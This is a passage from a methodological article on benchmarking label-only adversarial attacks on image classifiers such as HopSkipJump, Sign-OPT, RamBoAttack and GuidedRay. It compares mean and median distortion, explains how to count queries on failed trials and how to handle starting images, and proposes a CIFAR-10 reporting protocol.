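The ranking of attacks can depend on the score, even on a single test set. On the balanced CIFAR-10 set of 900 trials that Vo and colleagues built, the Boundary Attack ranked third of five attacks by mean distortion but last by median distortion.

| Attack (CIFAR-10, 50,000 queries) | Mean | Median | Standard deviation | Success rate at 0.3 |
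|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 0.399 | 0.319 | 0.404 | 45.2% |
| HopSkipJump | 0.460 | 0.273 | 0.683 | 55.3% |
| Sign-OPT | 0.420 | 0.267 | 0.562 | 59.1% |
| RamBoAttack (HopSkipJump first) | 0.300 | 0.260 | 0.178 | 59.9% |
| RamBoAttack (Sign-OPT first) | 0.306 | 0.261 | 0.193 | 60.1% |

The size of one attack's lead over another also depends on the score. The version of RamBoAttack that begins with HopSkipJump beats Sign-OPT by 29% on the mean but by less than 3% on the median.

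### How a few hard cases move the mean

The median distortion depends only on the trials in the middle when they are sorted by distortion. If the worst tenth of the trials ended at a distortion of 10 instead of 1, the median would stay the same and the mean would rise by 0.9. Earlier papers mostly reported medians, so Vo and colleagues also report the mean to show the effect of the worst trials.

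It takes surprisingly few bad trials to produce Sign-OPT's results. Suppose that every ordinary trial ended at 0.27, about the median, and that a share $h$ of the trials stalled at a higher distortion $b$. To match the mean and the standard deviation in the table, $h$ and $b$ have to satisfy

$$0.27 + h(b-0.27) = 0.420, \qquad h(1-h)(b-0.27)^2 = 0.562^2.$$

The solution is $h \approx 0.067$ and $b \approx 2.5$, or about 60 stalled trials out of 900. RamBoAttack's mean is 0.12 lower, a total of 108 over the 900 trials. Reducing those 60 trials from 2.5 to 0.7 would account for the whole difference, even if no other trial improved. The real results are more spread out than this, since 41% of Sign-OPT's trials ended above 0.3.

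The same calculation gives about 63 stalled trials for HopSkipJump and 34 for the Boundary Attack. The Boundary Attack may therefore do worse on a typical pair but less often fail badly, though this advantage appears only with a large query budget. After 25,000 queries, its mean was 0.674, the highest of the five attacks. That mean fell by 41% over the next 25,000 queries, compared with 20% for Sign-OPT and 9% for HopSkipJump, so many of its bad results at 25,000 queries came from slow runs that were still making progress.

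The Boundary Attack's lead over Sign-OPT on the mean could also be chance. If the trials were independent, the difference of 0.021 would have a standard error of about 0.023. RamBoAttack's lead of 0.120 over Sign-OPT is about six times its standard error. These standard errors are rough because trials that share a source image make the true errors larger, while comparing the attacks pair by pair could make them smaller.

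### What the standard deviation and success curves add

On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of the distortion is larger than the mean for both HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT. Since distortion can't be negative, this suggests a long tail of bad results. RamBoAttack's standard deviation is less than a third of Sign-OPT's, which is further evidence that RamBoAttack removed much of this tail.

The standard deviation is hard to interpret without the mean and the median. On ImageNet after 25,000 queries, the Boundary Attack had a standard deviation of 18.4, but its median of 32.9 was above its mean of 31.8. A few stalled trials can't explain that result, because the typical trial was already bad.

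A success curve contains more information than any of these numbers. It gives the share of trials $S(\varepsilon)$ that end at or below each distortion $\varepsilon$. The median is the point where the curve crosses 50%, and the mean is the area between the curve and the 100% line:

$$\text{mean} = \int_0^\infty \big(1 - S(\varepsilon)\big)\, d\varepsilon.$$

The difference between two means is therefore the net area between two success curves. At a distortion of 0.3, the curves for Sign-OPT and the better version of RamBoAttack are only one percentage point apart (nine trials out of 900), so comparing success rates at 0.3 alone would make the two attacks look almost equal. Most of RamBoAttack's advantage on the mean must come from other parts of the curve, probably the higher distortions, since it has few hard cases.

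On ImageNet, the mean and the median agree much better:

| Attack (ImageNet, 50,000 queries) | Mean | Median | Standard deviation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 23.73 | 20.71 | 15.65 | 16.6% |
| HopSkipJump | 7.09 | 4.87 | 5.11 | 82.0% |
| Sign-OPT | 7.79 | 5.87 | 7.84 | 73.3% |
| RamBoAttack (HopSkipJump first) | 4.80 | 3.92 | 3.70 | 93.1% |
| RamBoAttack (Sign-OPT first) | 5.02 | 3.84 | 4.57 | 92.3% |

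In this comparison, the first version of RamBoAttack beats Sign-OPT by 38% on the mean and 33% on the median, so it must have improved many ordinary trials as well as the stalled ones.

The table in the paper doesn't give the distortion threshold for the ImageNet success rates, and no single threshold fits all of its rows at 25,000 queries. HopSkipJump has a median distortion of 10.87 and succeeds in more than half of its trials (51.4%), so the threshold must be at least 10.87. Sign-OPT has a median of 9.81 and succeeds in fewer than half (46.3%), so the threshold must be below 9.81. A threshold of 10 would fit if the two medians had been swapped, but the error could be elsewhere. Readers could resolve such questions if papers published the final distortion of every trial.

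### Counting the queries of failed trials

Papers that fix a distortion limit often report how many queries an attack needed to get below it. Most failed trials have no such number, so many papers average over only the successful trials. This improves an attack's score when it fails on hard pairs, because the average leaves out the trials that used the most queries.

Suppose attack A succeeds on 80 of 100 pairs with 1,000 queries each. Attack B does the same on those 80 pairs and also solves 15 harder ones with 4,000 queries each. B averages 1,474 queries over its successful trials, so it appears to need 47% more queries than A, although it does at least as well on every pair. If each failure counts as the full budget of 5,000 queries, the averages are 1,800 for A and 1,650 for B, which correctly ranks B ahead of A.

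The results in *GuidedRay* show how much this matters in practice. The paper gives average and median queries for successful trials only, and prints the success rates next to them for this reason. The last column below recalculates the averages with each failure counted as 5,000 queries. (Bounce and Tangent are two newer attacks that use the geometry of the boundary. RayS searches over the same plus-and-minus directions as GuidedRay, but needs no image of the target class.)

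| Dataset | Attack | Success rate | Median, successes only | Average, successes only | Average, all trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | RayS | 38.9% | 1,302 | 1,664 | 3,702 |
| CIFAR-10 | HopSkipJump | 51.8% | 2,466 | 2,556 | 3,734 |
| CIFAR-10 | Bounce | 69.5% | 2,472 | 2,568 | 3,310 |
| CIFAR-10 | GuidedRay | 81.0% | 1,300 | 1,628 | 2,269 |
| ImageNet | Bounce | 29.0% | 750 | 1,452 | 3,971 |
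| ImageNet | Tangent | 33.3% | 772 | 1,481 | 3,828 |
| ImageNet | HopSkipJump | 35.5% | 994 | 1,654 | 3,812 |
| ImageNet | GuidedRay | 40.2% | 645 | 1,169 | 3,460 |

On CIFAR-10, Bounce has a lower average query count than RayS over all trials. RayS seems to need about a third fewer queries only when failed trials are excluded, and it succeeded in far fewer trials than Bounce. The RayS median of 1,302 queries is just as misleading, because RayS failed in 61% of the trials and its median over all trials is above 5,000.

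On ImageNet, the order of the three older attacks in the table reverses when the average covers all trials instead of only the successful ones. Bounce goes from the lowest average of the three to the highest. GuidedRay ranks first either way.

*GuidedRay* also reports a score without this bias, the area under the curve of success rate against queries, divided by the budget. If $T_i$ is the number of queries trial $i$ needed, or 5,000 if it failed, this area equals

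$$1 - \frac{\text{average of } T_i}{5{,}000}.$$

For GuidedRay on CIFAR-10, this gives $1 - 2{,}269/5{,}000 = 0.546$, which matches the published value. The area and the average over all trials therefore always rank attacks in the same order. But both count a trial that would have succeeded after 5,100 queries the same as one that would never have succeeded.

Another score in the paper is the number of queries an attack needs before 20% or 30% of all trials have succeeded. On CIFAR-10, RayS was the fastest of the older attacks to reach 20%, with 1,329 queries, but Bounce was the fastest to reach 30%, with 2,133. This score includes failed trials in the total, but it depends only on the easiest 20% or 30% of the pairs, so an attack could stall on every hard pair without affecting it.

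### Rules for starting images

The simplest rule is to give every attack the same starting image in each trial, as *GuidedRay* does. *LBA* (2026) similarly uses the same initialization method for all attacks that see only a text classifier's label. The second rule is weaker if the method draws at random, because two attacks can then start from different texts.

The number of images also matters. GuidedRay's gain from using 30 images instead of one was far larger than its lead over HopSkipJump. If a new attack may use 30 images, the older attacks should get the same 30 and a reasonable way to choose among them.

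Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a review of 164 attacks on image classifiers, show that a ranking can reverse when the older attack gets the same extra resource as the new one. ODS-RGF, which used four local networks to guide its search, needed 1,242 queries on average, compared with 2,317 for the older Square Attack, which used none. They then combined Square Attack with the same four networks. The combined attack first tried adversarial examples made on these networks and ran Square Attack only on the images where those examples failed. It needed 117 queries on average and succeeded on every image.

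A fair comparison must also count the queries an attack uses to choose its starting image. The method of Reza and colleagues takes about 110 queries to choose among 50 images. That is 0.2% of a 50,000-query budget but 22% of a 500-query budget, so omitting these queries would distort the results most at small budgets.

Attacks that need no starting image belong in a separate part of the table because they assume less about the attacker. They should still be included, since an attack that uses less information can succeed more often. On CIFAR-10, RayS succeeded in 14.1% of trials after 1,000 queries, while the best of the four older attacks that received a target-class image succeeded in 10.8%. But on ImageNet, RayS had no successes in 1,000 trials with up to 5,000 queries.

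*GuidedRay* also tests a version of RayS that starts in the direction of a target-class image. On CIFAR-100, this version did only slightly better than the original RayS and much worse than the GuidedRay attack. The comparison helps separate the benefit of the image from the benefit of the method that uses it.

### When the same start favours one attack

Giving every attack the same starting image can still favour one of them. In Vo and colleagues' example of one car and two dogs, starting all three older attacks from the first dog picture would have favoured the Boundary Attack.

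Averaging over several randomly chosen starts largely solves this problem. Suppose attack A ends at 0.4 from one dog picture and 1.2 from another, and attack B does the reverse. Either picture alone would make one attack look three times as good as the other, but both average 0.8. Over hundreds of trials, each with its own random starting image, most of this luck cancels out. It doesn't if one picture is used as the start for a whole class, or if the researcher chooses the starts with a method that happens to suit one attack.

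The average over several starting images estimates how well an attacker with one random image would do. The best result over ten starting images applies to an attacker who can try all ten, and that attacker's query count is the total for all ten runs.

One could also argue that choosing a start is part of the attack. If an attack comes with a good selection method, forcing it to use a random image hides one of its strengths. Researchers can compare complete attacks by letting each one choose from the same pool of images and counting the queries it uses to choose, while identical starts let them compare the search methods alone. The software by Zheng and colleagues makes this easier because initialization is a separate block that users can replace.

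### What a stalled attack says about the model

A run's final distortion is only an upper bound on the true minimum, so a hard case is not evidence that the classifier is robust at that point. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, make the same point about attacks with full access to the network. A model may seem to resist an attack because its defence is strong or because the attack is weak.

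*GuidedRay* reports a test on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network in which HopSkipJump succeeded in 1.2% of targeted trials within 5,000 queries, while GuidedRay succeeded in 5.7%. Someone who had used only HopSkipJump would have thought the network withstood 98.8% of attempts, but at least 5.7% of the source images had an adversarial example within the distortion limit.

RamBoAttack outperformed C&W on the adversarially trained network, but it still succeeded in only about 43% of trials with 25,000 queries and a limit of 1.0. The failed trials include, in unknown proportions, images that are truly far from the target class and images where the attack got stuck.

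The usual way to tighten the bound is to run several attacks and keep the smallest distortion for each pair. Scionis and colleagues use this "attack frontier" to score individual attacks as well, with a measure that comes from *AttackBench* (2024), a comparison of 102 attacks that use gradients. Let $d_i$ be the distortion that an attack reaches on pair $i$, $b_i$ the smallest distortion that any attack reaches on that pair, and $E$ the largest of the $b_i$. If the classifier labels all the source images correctly, the score is

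$$\frac{E - \text{average of } \min(d_i, E)}{E - \text{average of } b_i}.$$

An attack that matches the best known result on every pair scores 1. Here is an invented example with five pairs:

| Pair | Attack A | Attack B | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

A is closer on four of the five pairs and has the better median, at 0.3 compared with 0.4. But A stalls on pair 5, so its score is lower, at $(0.8-0.48)/(0.8-0.40) = 0.80$ compared with 0.85 for B. Unlike an average, the table also shows that pair 5 is hard for A even though a much closer image exists, since B finds one. On pair 4, neither attack gets below 0.8, so the target region may really be further away.

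The score has two drawbacks for studying hard cases. It treats every distortion above $E$ the same, so A's score would not change if pair 5 had ended at 14 instead of 1.4. It also depends on which attacks are in the comparison, so a strong new attack can lower the scores of all the others.

An attack's score can also change with the network. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) therefore distinguishes a "local" score on one model from a "global" score averaged over many. Bugs can also cause bad results. *AttackBench* reports five programming errors in the attacks it tested, and different results from different implementations of the same attack. Before calling a pair hard, a researcher should check that a second implementation stalls on it too.

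Rankings of models are just as sensitive to the distortion limit as rankings of attacks. When Scionis and colleagues varied the limit in the $l_2$ norm, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places. They recommend comparing whole curves instead of results at one limit.

### A reporting protocol for CIFAR-10

The following protocol is one way to apply these points. It uses the balanced design, but with more starting images and no repeated pictures.

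1. **Pairs.** For each of the 90 ordered class pairs, draw ten source images and give each one three starting images from the target class. Use only pictures that the network labels correctly, and use each picture once. This takes 90 source images and 270 starting images per class, or 360 of the 1,000 test images in each class.
2. **Runs.** Run every attack once on each of the 2,700 pairs with 50,000 queries. Then draw 100 pairs at random and run each attack on them five more times with new random seeds. These extra runs show how much of the variation is chance.
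3. **Queries.** Count every query, including those spent on choosing or testing a start. Record the best distortion so far after 1,000, 5,000, 10,000, 25,000 and 50,000 queries. Also record the computing time, as Suya and colleagues recommend.
4. **Scores.** At each of these budgets, report the mean, the median, the standard deviation, the distortion that 95% of runs stay below, and the full success curve. Give the share of runs that end at 0.9 or above. For any average number of queries, count a failed run as the full budget.
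5. **Comparisons.** For each pair of attacks, report how often each one ended closer to the source image. Estimate the uncertainty by resampling source images together with all their runs.
6. **Other attackers.** Use separate tables for attacks that need no starting image and for those that may choose from a larger pool.
7. **Data.** Publish the network's weights, the list of image pairs, the random seeds and the final distortion of every run.

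The main test takes up to 135 million queries per attack, and the repeated runs take another 25 million. The total of 160 million is less than 4% of what the exhaustive test needs. At 10,000 queries a second, roughly the speed estimated earlier for Vo and colleagues' small network, testing one attack would take about four and a half hours.

If 5% of pairs are hard for an attack, the main test should contain about 135 hard pairs. Assuming a correlation of 0.2 between runs that share a source image, the standard error of the estimated 5% rate would be about half a percentage point.
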